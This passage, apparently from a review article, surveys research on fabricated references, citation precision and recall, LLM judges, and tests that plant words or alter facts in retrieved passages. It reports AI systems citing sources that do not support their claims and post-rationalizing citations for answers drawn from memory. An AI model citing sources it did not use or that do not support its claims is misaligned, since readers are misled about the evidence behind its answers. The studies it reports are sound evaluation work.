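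Chatbots can't be responsible for all of these. The share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Some errors have ordinary causes. One wrong title, for a paper on a method called AugMix, appears in 16 papers, and Xu and colleagues traced it to the "cite" button on a website where many researchers look up papers. By contrast, a 2025 paper cites "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in a "Journal of Software Engineering", which looks much more like something a model made up.

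*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found a steeper rise at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three major conferences on language technology. The researchers' program flagged 2,950 of 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 for at least one reference that it couldn't match, and they confirmed by hand that 295 of these had a non-existent reference. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP, the last of the three conferences that year. Only 5% of papers with a single flagged reference had a non-existent one, compared with 61% of those with four flags and all of those with nine or more. Sakai and colleagues warn against penalizing authors for a non-existent reference alone, since it may come from a faulty database or reference manager.

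Neither study could check every scientific field by hand. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers with large scholarly databases and then with Google Scholar, and tracked the share that matched nothing. Before chatbots, that share was stable and reflected formatting problems, obscure sources and mistakes by the matching program. Zhao and colleagues treat this earlier share as a baseline and count only the excess as hallucinated, without deciding whether any particular reference is real.

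By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, a site for preprints mainly in physics, mathematics and computing. It was 0.21% on bioRxiv, the equivalent for biology, 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical papers, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Zhao and colleagues extend the trend to the end of the year and estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in these four collections in 2025. Most of the affected papers have a few bad references among many good ones. Over the period, the share of arXiv papers with some unmatched references, but no more than 10%, grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points.

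Subtracting a baseline removes the program's errors only if they stay constant over time. Databases take a while to list new work, and authors now cite more model descriptions and blog posts, so real references from 2025 may be harder to match than those from 2021. Zhao and colleagues filter out non-academic sources, and got similar results in additional tests. They also found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggests AI assistance, which database delays wouldn't explain. The rise is therefore very probably real, but the exact total is much less certain.

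### The audit that withdrew its own result

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reports 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%, in a study of 50 survey papers about language models. This corrected version, from November 2026, withdraws the study's January claim that 17.0% of the references led to no source. The author rechecked the data after a reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of errors.

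The original program had read the references from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear. Many references include a DOI, a permanent code that identifies a publication. When the space after a DOI was missing, the program treated the following text as part of the DOI, found no match and recorded the reference as hallucinated. It also mistook fragments of tables and captions for references, and extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

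For the new audit, İlter read the references from the files the authors had written their papers in. The new program automatically verified as real works 652 of the 939 references that the first version had flagged as phantoms. Another 208 matched no entry in any reference list and were probably fragments. None of the 939 was a fabrication. Nine of the 13 actual fabrications were in papers that the first program had failed to read.

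Those 13 were also hard to find automatically. Nine combined parts of real publications, such as an existing method with invented authors and an altered title. One cited a well-known paper, Self-Refine, by its correct arXiv number but with made-up authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title, so looking up the number appears to confirm the citation. The new program's first pass put only five of the 13 in its most suspicious categories, because the other titles resembled real ones. İlter found the rest by reading the entries, with help from Claude. No second person checked those judgements, and most of them didn't involve a separate search, so the 0.14% is also somewhat uncertain.

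Any search for something rare can turn up more false alarms than real cases. Suppose that 14 of 10,000 references are fabricated, and that a program catches all 14 but wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. About 100 of its 114 flags will be false. Hand checks in the other studies found the same pattern. Xu and colleagues confirmed 29% of their flagged references as invalid, and Sakai and colleagues confirmed 10% of their flagged papers. Publishing the raw counts would have overstated the problem about threefold in the first study and tenfold in the second. An automated count is only credible once people have checked samples of both the references the program flagged and those it passed.

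By that standard, Rao and colleagues' rates for AI products are provisional. They used a browser to check links with ambiguous results, but not the links they counted as fabricated. Fabrication is more common in their data than in published papers, so false alarms should distort their rates less. The lowest rates, around 3%, are the least reliable because a modest number of unarchived pages could account for them.

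### Consequences in courts and publishing

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York lawyer filed a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The court sanctioned him. That was an early chatbot, but the problem persists. Zhao and colleagues cite a New York Times report from April 2026 in which a leading law firm attributed errors in a court filing to AI hallucinations. They also cite the case of a University of Hong Kong professor who gave up an associate deanship in December 2025 over AI-generated references. In all these cases, the people who signed the document bore responsibility for it, regardless of what the product had displayed to them.

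In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 91.5% said that authors are mainly responsible for accurate references, but 41.5% admitted copying reference entries without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 77% said they don't check references thoroughly. The organizers of ICLR, a major AI conference, have warned authors about fabricated citations, and Rao and colleagues mention a paper withdrawn from the conference after reviewers noticed AI-generated references.

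Screening at arXiv stops some non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 papers that its moderators had rejected and found a hallucination rate of 2.2% by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. But the moderators don't systematically check reference lists, and an estimated 78.8% of non-existent references still got through. Journals seem to remove few of them later. Zhao and colleagues also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. That figure may be too high, because some unmatched references are real works that an editor would have no reason to remove.

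A fabricated reference becomes harder to detect once it is in print. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there with no real publication behind them. Their own program treats a title as real if several papers cite it consistently, so it would accept a fabricated reference that enough authors had copied.

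## When the source exists, does it support the claim?

A working link shows that a page exists. Someone has to read the page and compare it with the sentence that cites it to find out whether it supports the claim. Checking support therefore takes longer than checking links, and the result depends on who reads the page.

### Filling in two tables

Researchers usually start by splitting the answer into statements, often one per sentence. They set aside sentences that make no factual claim, such as "Would you like to learn more?", and fetch the text of every source the answer lists. Then they fill in two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation table records which statements cite which sources, and a program can fill it in from the citation markers in the answer. The support table records which sources support which statements, whether or not the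 answer cites them there. A person or an LLM has to judge every cell of the support table.

Suppose an AI product answers a question about the invented Port Ellery ferry with four statements. It lists three sources: the Courier article from October 2023, the operator's timetable page and the operator's annual report for 2024. This is the citation table:

| Statement | Courier article | Timetable page | Annual report |
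|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The ferry cut its winter crossings by 40% in 2024. | cited | – | – |
| 2. The crossing takes 25 minutes. | cited | cited | – |
| 3. Passenger numbers have fallen by a quarter since 2019. | – | cited | – |
| 4. The last boat leaves at 6 pm. | – | cited | – |

After reading the sources, a grader fills in the support table:

| Statement | Courier article | Timetable page | Annual report |
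|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Winter crossings | – | – | supports |
| 2. Crossing time | supports | supports | – |
| 3. Passenger numbers | – | – | – |
| 4. Last boat | – | supports | – |

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Three of the answer's five citations have a matching entry in the support table, so its precision is 3/5, or 60%. Citation recall is the share of statements that their own citations fully support. Statements 2 and 4 meet this standard, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. A statement is unsupported if none of the listed sources support it, whether or not it cites them. Only statement 3 is unsupported, so the share of unsupported statements is 1/4, or 25%.

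Statement 1 fails on recall because the answer cites the Courier article, in which the operator was only considering the cut. It doesn't count as unsupported, because the annual report, which is also in the source list, confirms the cut. A reader who follows the link will still doubt a true sentence.

In symbols, let C(i,j) be 1 if statement i cites source j and 0 otherwise, and let S(i,j) be 1 if source j supports statement i and 0 otherwise. Then:

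- precision = Σ C(i,j)·S(i,j) / Σ C(i,j), summed over all cells
- recall = the share of rows i in which C(i,j)·S(i,j) = 1 for at least one source j
- unsupported share = the share of rows i in which S(i,j) = 0 for every source j

Recall is calculated as if a source supports a statement either completely or not at all, but a statement may need two sources, one for each half.

A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. If it attaches a correct citation to one sentence and leaves nine others without citations, its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%.

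### Four search engines in 2023

The definitions of precision and recall for citations come from Liu, Zhang and Liang's *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). They put 1,450 questions to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. Thirty-four crowd workers graded the answers, spending about four minutes on each one that had citations. A statement counted as supported if an ordinary reader would accept it with the words "According to these web pages" in front. Liu and colleagues expected a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because some readers may not know what others find obvious.

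They also count partly supporting citations as correct when the cited pages together support the whole sentence. In their example, a sentence about cycling cites one page for better cardiovascular health and another for lower cholesterol. But if another cited page supports the whole sentence alone, the partly supporting one counts against precision.

On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the statements (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported their statement (precision). Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity, and precision from 63.6% for YouChat to 89.5% for Bing Chat.

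The crowd workers also rated how helpful the answers seemed, and the products with more precise citations got lower ratings. The correlation was −0.96, but four products are too few to show much. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains it. Bing Chat's sentences stayed closest to the wording of its sources. A source almost always supports a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may not answer the question. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied from pages about biological evolution. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu concluded that the most convincing statements deserve the most suspicion.

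SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tested whether the sources that language models cited supported their medical statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports that in this test valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even from models that retrieved documents first.

### Chatbots and research agents in August 2025

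DeepTRACE, the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, automated the two-table method with GPT-5 as the judge. It put 303 questions to nine products or modes, and its results are dated 27 August 2025. More than half the questions came from a debate website, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the rest.

The audit calls precision "citation accuracy" and adds "citation thoroughness", the share of all pairs of statement and supporting source that the answer cites. In the ferry example, the support table has four entries and the answer cites three of them, so thoroughness is 75%. The results table covers five research modes and GPT-5 with ordinary web search.

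| System | Sources listed (average) | Sources never cited | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 18.3 | 0% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 57.2 | 66.3% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 32.6% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 7.7 | 57.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
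| Gemini Deep Research | 33.2 | 14.5% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 13.5 | 51.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarize citation accuracy as 40–80% across systems, but GPT-5 with web search falls below that range. The lower end is also uncertain, because the paper lists Gemini at 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. Three ordinary search products, from You.com, Microsoft and Perplexity, scored between 40% and 68%.

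YouChat's research mode listed 57 sources per answer and left two-thirds of them uncited. Such a list makes an answer look thoroughly researched, but readers can't tell which sentence, if any, an uncited source is meant to support. The researchers also calculated the smallest set of sources that would still cover every supported statement. That set contained 87.5% of the listed sources for GPT-5 Deep Research and 5.5% for Perplexity's research mode.

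The unsupported share covers only statements that the judge considered relevant to the question. For Gemini that was 12.4% of about 24 statements, so its 53.6% is based on roughly three statements per answer. Perplexity's sources supported only 2.5% of its relevant statements, yet 58% of its citations were counted as accurate. These figures are hard to reconcile unless a few answers contained most of the accurate citations, or the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant. GPT-5 Deep Research stands out on every measure in the table, by a margin that the method alone is unlikely to explain.

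### Working links to relevant pages

*Cited but Not Verified*, published in May 2026 by researchers at the consultancy PwC, separately assesses whether a citation's link works, whether the page is about the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supports its facts. A program tests the link, and an LLM judge decides the other two. A citation fails the fact check if the page contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

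The researchers tested 14 models on research questions from two public collections. All the models ran inside an agent they had built, so the results apply to the models and not to ChatGPT or Gemini as products that customers use.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Passes fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
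| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 100% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
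| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but only 39–77% of the citations passed the fact check. For the three open models, 24–51% passed. Pixtral Large produced a cited report for only 17% of the questions, so its score rests on few reports. A reader who only opened GPT-5.4's links and glanced at the headlines would find almost nothing wrong, though about half of its citations failed the fact check.

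One rule in the method probably lowers the scores. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have no citation of their own. If a paragraph about the ferry had three sentences and one link at the end, the source would have to support all three. Many writers do use a closing citation this way. But if the model's link was for the last sentence only, the method records two failures. Liu and colleagues would have counted two sentences without a citation, which lowers recall but not precision.

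OpenAI's models produced the most citations and passed 39–59% of the time, while Anthropic's passed 52–77% of the time. *Cited but Not Verified* interprets this as a trade-off between the number of citations and their accuracy. But the companies' models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish such a trade-off.

### More searching, less support

The same researchers tested the effect of search depth more directly by limiting how many tool calls two models could make. Tool calls are the requests an agent sends to its search and reading tools. The researchers raised the limit in steps from 2 to 150.

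| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 passes fact check | Claude Opus 4.6 passes fact check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's pass rate fell by 62 percentage points and Claude's by 22, an average of 42 points. *Cited but Not Verified* reports this average as "42%", which a reader could take for a relative fall. In relative terms, GPT-5.4's rate fell by 79% and Claude's by 28%. The shares of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92% throughout, so neither of these simpler tests would have revealed the decline.

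The researchers attribute this to information overload, in which a model that has gathered more pages keeps worse track of which fact came from which page. That fits the pipelines of Hirsch and colleagues, where most of the agents that combined several sources made many mistakes. But an agent with only two tool calls may well also write a shorter report with simpler claims, which are easier to support. Separating the two causes would require varying the number of pages while keeping the claims the same.

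The results also don't include the number of citations behind each percentage. A rate of 80.0% could mean 4 out of 5 or 400 out of 500, and reports based on two tool calls probably contain few citations, so the rates at two calls are less certain than they look. The declines between 10 and 150 calls don't depend on those rates. Claude fell from 74% to 58% and GPT-5.4 from 46% to 17%, although more than half of GPT-5.4's drop came in the last step.

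### How well LLM judges agree with people

All of these automated results depend on a model to judge whether a page supports a sentence. To test the model they used, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had two people label 100 pairs of statement and source. The correlation between the model's labels and the people's was 0.62, which the researchers call moderate. If the model and the people had each marked half of the pairs as supported, a correlation of 0.62 would mean they agreed on 81 of the 100.

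Other comparisons give similar levels of agreement, but the judges err in different directions. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims and their citations. The LLM judge agreed with them 75% of the time on whether a citation supported a claim and 69% on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge rated the claim fully supported and the researchers didn't. The judges in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) were stricter. They agreed with one annotator on 80–90% of 102 claims, and GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the annotator considered supported.

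People don't always agree with each other either. Two annotators in the multimodal audit gave the same label to 88% of the 49 claims they both read, and pairs of crowd workers in Liu and colleagues' study agreed at least 82% of the time. So some of the disagreement between judges and people is about borderline cases, where no label is clearly right.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, the PwC group (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) later tested how well AI judges check citations. They planted errors in about 60% of the cited claims in a report on 25 topics. One altered sentence called a Taylor series a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. Six models voted on whether the source supported the claim in each of 624 pairs, and a human reviewer checked every verdict and settled the disagreements. Eight judges then checked the same pairs.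 They rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of error, but also between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. The more expensive judges weren't reliably better. The test used a single document with many planted errors, so the rates may be lower on ordinary reports.

If the judge in *Cited but Not Verified* was similarly strict, the true rates of support are higher than the published ones, but the published results limit how much higher. Claude Opus 4.5's citations passed 76.8% of the time, so even if every one was sound, the judge rejected at most 23.2% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4's citations passed 47.7% of the time. If the judge was equally strict with them, at most 47.7/76.8 = 62% were sound. At least 38% would still have failed to support their claims, far more than the share of dead links.

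That calculation assumes a judge makes the same mistakes on every system's output, which isn't always true. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, much of the disagreement came from one system, Elicit, whose claims the researchers often found confusing. Without Elicit's claims, agreement on individual citations rose from 75% to 81%.

### What the judge gets to read

A judge can't find support in text it doesn't receive. About 15% of the source pages in the DeepTRACE audit were behind a paywall or unavailable, and DeepTRACE excluded them from the calculations that needed the page's text. If the only source for a true statement is a paywalled newspaper article, the statement looks unsupported.

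Some pipelines also cut long pages before the judge reads them. *Cited but Not Verified* passes only the first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, to its relevance check. That is usually enough to identify the topic, but the sentence that supports a figure may come much later. Neither the paper nor the judge instructions that Leung and colleagues printed for the same pipeline mention such a limit for the fact check, so it may have used whole pages, though neither source confirms this.

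In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn that checking only the beginning of each passage raises the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold. They instead moved a window across the full text, so that support anywhere in it counted.

### Why rates from different studies don't compare

Goo and colleagues also measured how much the results depend on the choice of checker. They ran five automatic checkers on the same set of answers to scientific questions from four open models. The most lenient checker flagged about 3% of the citations as unsupported, and the strictest flagged up to 18%. Three of the checkers examined the same 300 cited sentences and largely agreed on which citations were sound, but when one flagged a citation, another accepted it 60–80% of the time.

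Goo and colleagues also tested the checkers on claims that people had labelled. The most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest caught 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones. But on the models' own answers, the strictest checker flagged no more than 18% of citations. If it had rejected three-quarters of the supported citations there too, it would have flagged most of the citations. A checker's error rate on one set of texts is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another, and a fixed correction can't convert one study's results into another's.

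The studies also measure different things. In the ferry example, 40% of the citations are wrong, half of the statements lack full support from their own citations, and a quarter have no support in any listed source. Any of these figures could be reported in a headline as the answer's error rate. Even a careful summary can confuse the units. Stanford HAI states under the title of its article that "50% of generative search engine responses lack supportive citations", but Liu and colleagues' figure refers to sentences, not responses.

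The difference grows when a study counts only the answers that are fully supported. If each statement independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 20 statements has only a 0.95²⁰ = 36% chance of being fully supported. A company could then accurately advertise that 95% of its product's statements are supported, while a critic correctly reported that 64% of its answers contain an unsupported claim.

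Questions and systems vary as well. Goo and colleagues gave their models a fixed set of passages, whereas the agents in *Cited but Not Verified* had to find pages on the open web. That difference alone could explain much of the gap between their results. Liu and colleagues' 74.5% in 2023 and GPT-5.4's 47.7% in 2026 don't show that citations have got worse, because the earlier figure comes from people grading search engines' short answers and the later one from a model grading long reports. Comparisons within one study are safer, because every system gets the same questions, judge and counting rules. To measure a trend over time, someone would need to repeat an old test unchanged on new products.

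### Support from a source that deserves little trust

A citation can pass all these tests and still mislead, because the cited page may be wrong. When Goo and colleagues applied their checker to medical studies with known yes-or-no conclusions, its verdicts were almost unrelated to which conclusion was correct. They expected this, since the checker only compares a claim with a passage.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, give the example of an answer that recommends a product and cites a review by a paid affiliate. The review supports the recommendation, but a reader would want to know who paid for the review. They propose recording an omission only when the source has a relationship with the product, the answer adopts the source's claim, the relationship affects how a reader should take that claim, and the answer doesn't disclose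 the relationship. A manufacturer's own specification sheet can be a good source for a product's weight if the answer makes its origin clear. Their proposal is a specification that they have so far tested only on synthetic records, and they don't estimate how common such omissions are.

Source reliability also varies between products. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal et al., 2026) tested four assistants on 100 claims from five topics that attract misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics. But Perplexity's research mode did badly on support in the DeepTRACE audit, so a product can choose credible sources and still cite them for claims they don't support.

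A newer concern is that a language model may have written the cited page. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through their ordinary user interfaces. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 73% of them and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated. Pangram classified about 16% of those pages as AI-generated or likely to be.

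Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8% of its cited sources, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). These rates are based on roughly all the pages cited, including unreadable ones, and on that basis the overall rate would be about 12%. The flagged pages were spread over many websites, and the 25 most cited sites accounted for only 2.9% of them. The site factually.co, which had 28 flagged pages, describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and says on its home page that accuracy is hard.

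Allaham and Diakopoulos present their 16% as a lower bound. In their trials, Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. The human texts all dated from before 2022, so the trials didn't measure how often Pangram wrongly flags a recent page that a person wrote and then polished with AI. The researchers also couldn't establish who had written the cited pages.

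AI-generated text isn't necessarily inaccurate, and the audit didn't measure accuracy. Some of the flagged pages were on the websites of government bodies and established newspapers such as the Times of India, where an editor may have checked them. The risk is greatest on obscure sites that nobody edits. If a model invents a figure for such a page, and a search product later repeats the figure and cites the page, the page will support the product's sentence word for word. A second page with the same figure adds no evidence if its text came from the first.

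## Did the system actually use the source it cites?

Reading a cited page can't show whether the system used it. To find out, researchers change a model's input, run the model again and see whether its answer or citations change.

### What makes a citation faithful

In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues proposed calling a citation faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Others, such as Goo and colleagues, use "citation faithfulness" to mean only that the document supports the statement.

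In Wallat and colleagues' example about the capital of Germany, the model's input also includes a document praising Berlin's nightlife. Citing the document that names Berlin as the capital is correct, but not faithful if the model answered from memory. Citing the nightlife document just because it contains the word "Berlin" is neither correct nor faithful.

Two tests follow from the definition. Changing the relevant fact in the cited document should make the model change its statement or take it from another source. Adding irrelevant material to the input should not change the citation.

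### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, which Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model answered real search questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each question. The researchers then copied a cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and ran the model again. If the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase, they counted the citation as post-rationalized, on the grounds that the bare phrase gave the model no reason to cite it.

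When the model had earlier judged a passage relevant but not cited it, it cited the altered version in 57% of cases. The figure was 55% for passages it had cited for something else and 12% for random ones. The paper's abstract reports the highest figure as "up to 57% of the citations". This was the first measurement of its kind, but the percentages cover only the 63–70% of cases in which the planted phrase reappeared in the second answer. The researchers also didn't check how often the model would have cited those passages without the planted phrase.

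Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added that check in September in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and about 500 questions from each of four collections. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. A program took the four consecutive words with the most characters from a cited sentence, added them to another passage and ran the model again. It then found the matching sentence in the new answer and checked its citation.

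One question was who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The program then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

Khan and Bhuyan's control uses the same input without the planted words. They subtract one rate from the other:

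attributable rate = P(model cites the passage, words planted) − P(model cites the passage, nothing planted)

In the main version of the test, the words go into a passage that the search returned but the model didn't cite. Removing them restores the original input, and because the model always picks the most likely next word, it repeats its original answer. The control rate is therefore zero. In a second version, the program first swaps in a passage from an unrelated question. Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control rate in this version, and it was 17 in 7,625 across the four models they tested.

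| Question collection | Claims tested | Attributable rate, uncited passage | Attributable rate, unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 371 | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 319 | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 433 | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 864 | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The first three collections use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as one citation in seven, which fits two of the collections, but QAMPARI's rate is closer to one in eleven. They also report a pooled rate of 10.7%, but the counts in their table (170 of 1,987) give 8.6%.

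A third version plants words in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. If a citation anywhere in the new answer counts, the raw rates are 79–90%, but the control rate is 100% because the researchers had selected passages that the answer already cited. Planting the words therefore lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, whereas without the control, the raw rates would look like evidence of widespread post-rationalization. If only the citation on the matching sentence counts, the attributable rates are 11–20%, though only RAGTruth supplied enough questions for a reliable estimate.

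Khan and Bhuyan also object to counting only cases where the planted phrase reappears, as Wallat and colleagues did. Even with nothing planted, the chosen words reappeared in 60–74% of answers because the model had written them the first time. The two studies used different models, prompts and counting rules, so the fall from 57% to 14% doesn't show that models have improved.

### Does training on correct answers help?

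Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The agents' developers had trained all three from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when a program found its final answer correct. R-Search's training also rewarded steps in its search, but none of the agents was rewarded for citing the right passage.

None of them cited more faithfully than the base model. Search-R1's rates ranged from 1.2 points lower than the base model's to 4.3 points higher, and ReSearch's from 1.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. These differences could all be due to chance. R-Search did slightly worse than the base model on all four collections, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where its rate was 5.9% and the base model's was 2.9%.

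The design had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about seven percentage points. On Natural Questions, an improvement of that size would have halved the base model's rate of 14%, so the test could easily have missed a fall to 10%. The agents also couldn't search during the test and got the same five passages as the base model, so the result doesn't cover how they cite pages they have found themselves.

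### What a moved citation shows

When the Joker citation moved to the television episode, the model cited a passage that can't have been the source of its answer. The original citation may still have been faithful, because the model may have taken Ledger's name from the article the first time and been misled by the matching words the second time. The test measures how easily a few planted words can make a model cite the wrong passage. Search results in ordinary use contain no planted words, so the 14% doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

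The true share could be lower or higher. A model that always answered from memory and then picked the best-matching passage might pass the test every time, as long as four stray words never made a worse passage look like a better match. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model instructed to use only the passages might reasonably cite the planted one, because it does contain words from the claim. They didn't check a sample of cases by hand to see how often this explains the moves.

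Still, the weakness matters outside the laboratory because web pages often contain the right names in the wrong context, and a model that matches words can cite those pages by mistake.

### Changing the fact in the source

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran the other test in November. They chose a number, typically a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it must have used the passages. If it gave the original number, they counted the answer as coming from memory.

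When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that it was released on June 29, 1967. When the passages gave 1866 for the Seljuk Empire, it correctly answered that the empire began in 1037 but still cited two of them.

Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the method could classify came from memory. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so a citation did not indicate that the model had used a source.

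These rates also depend on details of the method. The first version of the test left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could still read the correct year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Changing the titles as well, and dropping cases in which the question itself contained the number, cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. The size of the false change matters too:

| Distance between the false date and the true one | Qwen2.5-7B, answers from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, answers from memory |
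|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may reject a passage with an absurd date even if it would have used the accurate version. The test then counts its answer as coming from memory, so the smallest date change is the best guide to how the model ordinarily uses passages. In about a quarter of the cases at the middle distance, Qwen2.5-14B gave a more helpful answer that reported the false date, gave the one it knew and warned that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as based on the passages.

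A model usually used the source even when it could answer correctly without it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the edited passages for 191 of those claims.

### Can a cheaper test replace these experiments?

Changing a fact and regenerating the answer is too slow for a product to do with every sentence, so Abbas and colleagues looked for shortcuts. They first tried programs that check whether a passage supports a claim, but these did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model picks a source that agrees with what it has already written. That explanation makes sense in ordinary use, where a support check would pass the claim because the source agrees with it.

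It doesn't explain the result of this experiment, though. The researchers removed the original number from every passage, so a claim from memory contradicted the passage it cited. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the claimed number, while over 96% of the cited claims drawn from the passages did. A good support check should have caught that difference, so these particular programs were also weak.

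The best shortcut compares the probability the model assigns to the disputed number with and without the passages. If the passages barely change its predictions, the number was probably already in the model's memory. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, this method identified which was which about 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. But claims from memory are rare, and at best 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. The method also can't show whether the model used the passages, because it only detects whether the number was already in memory.

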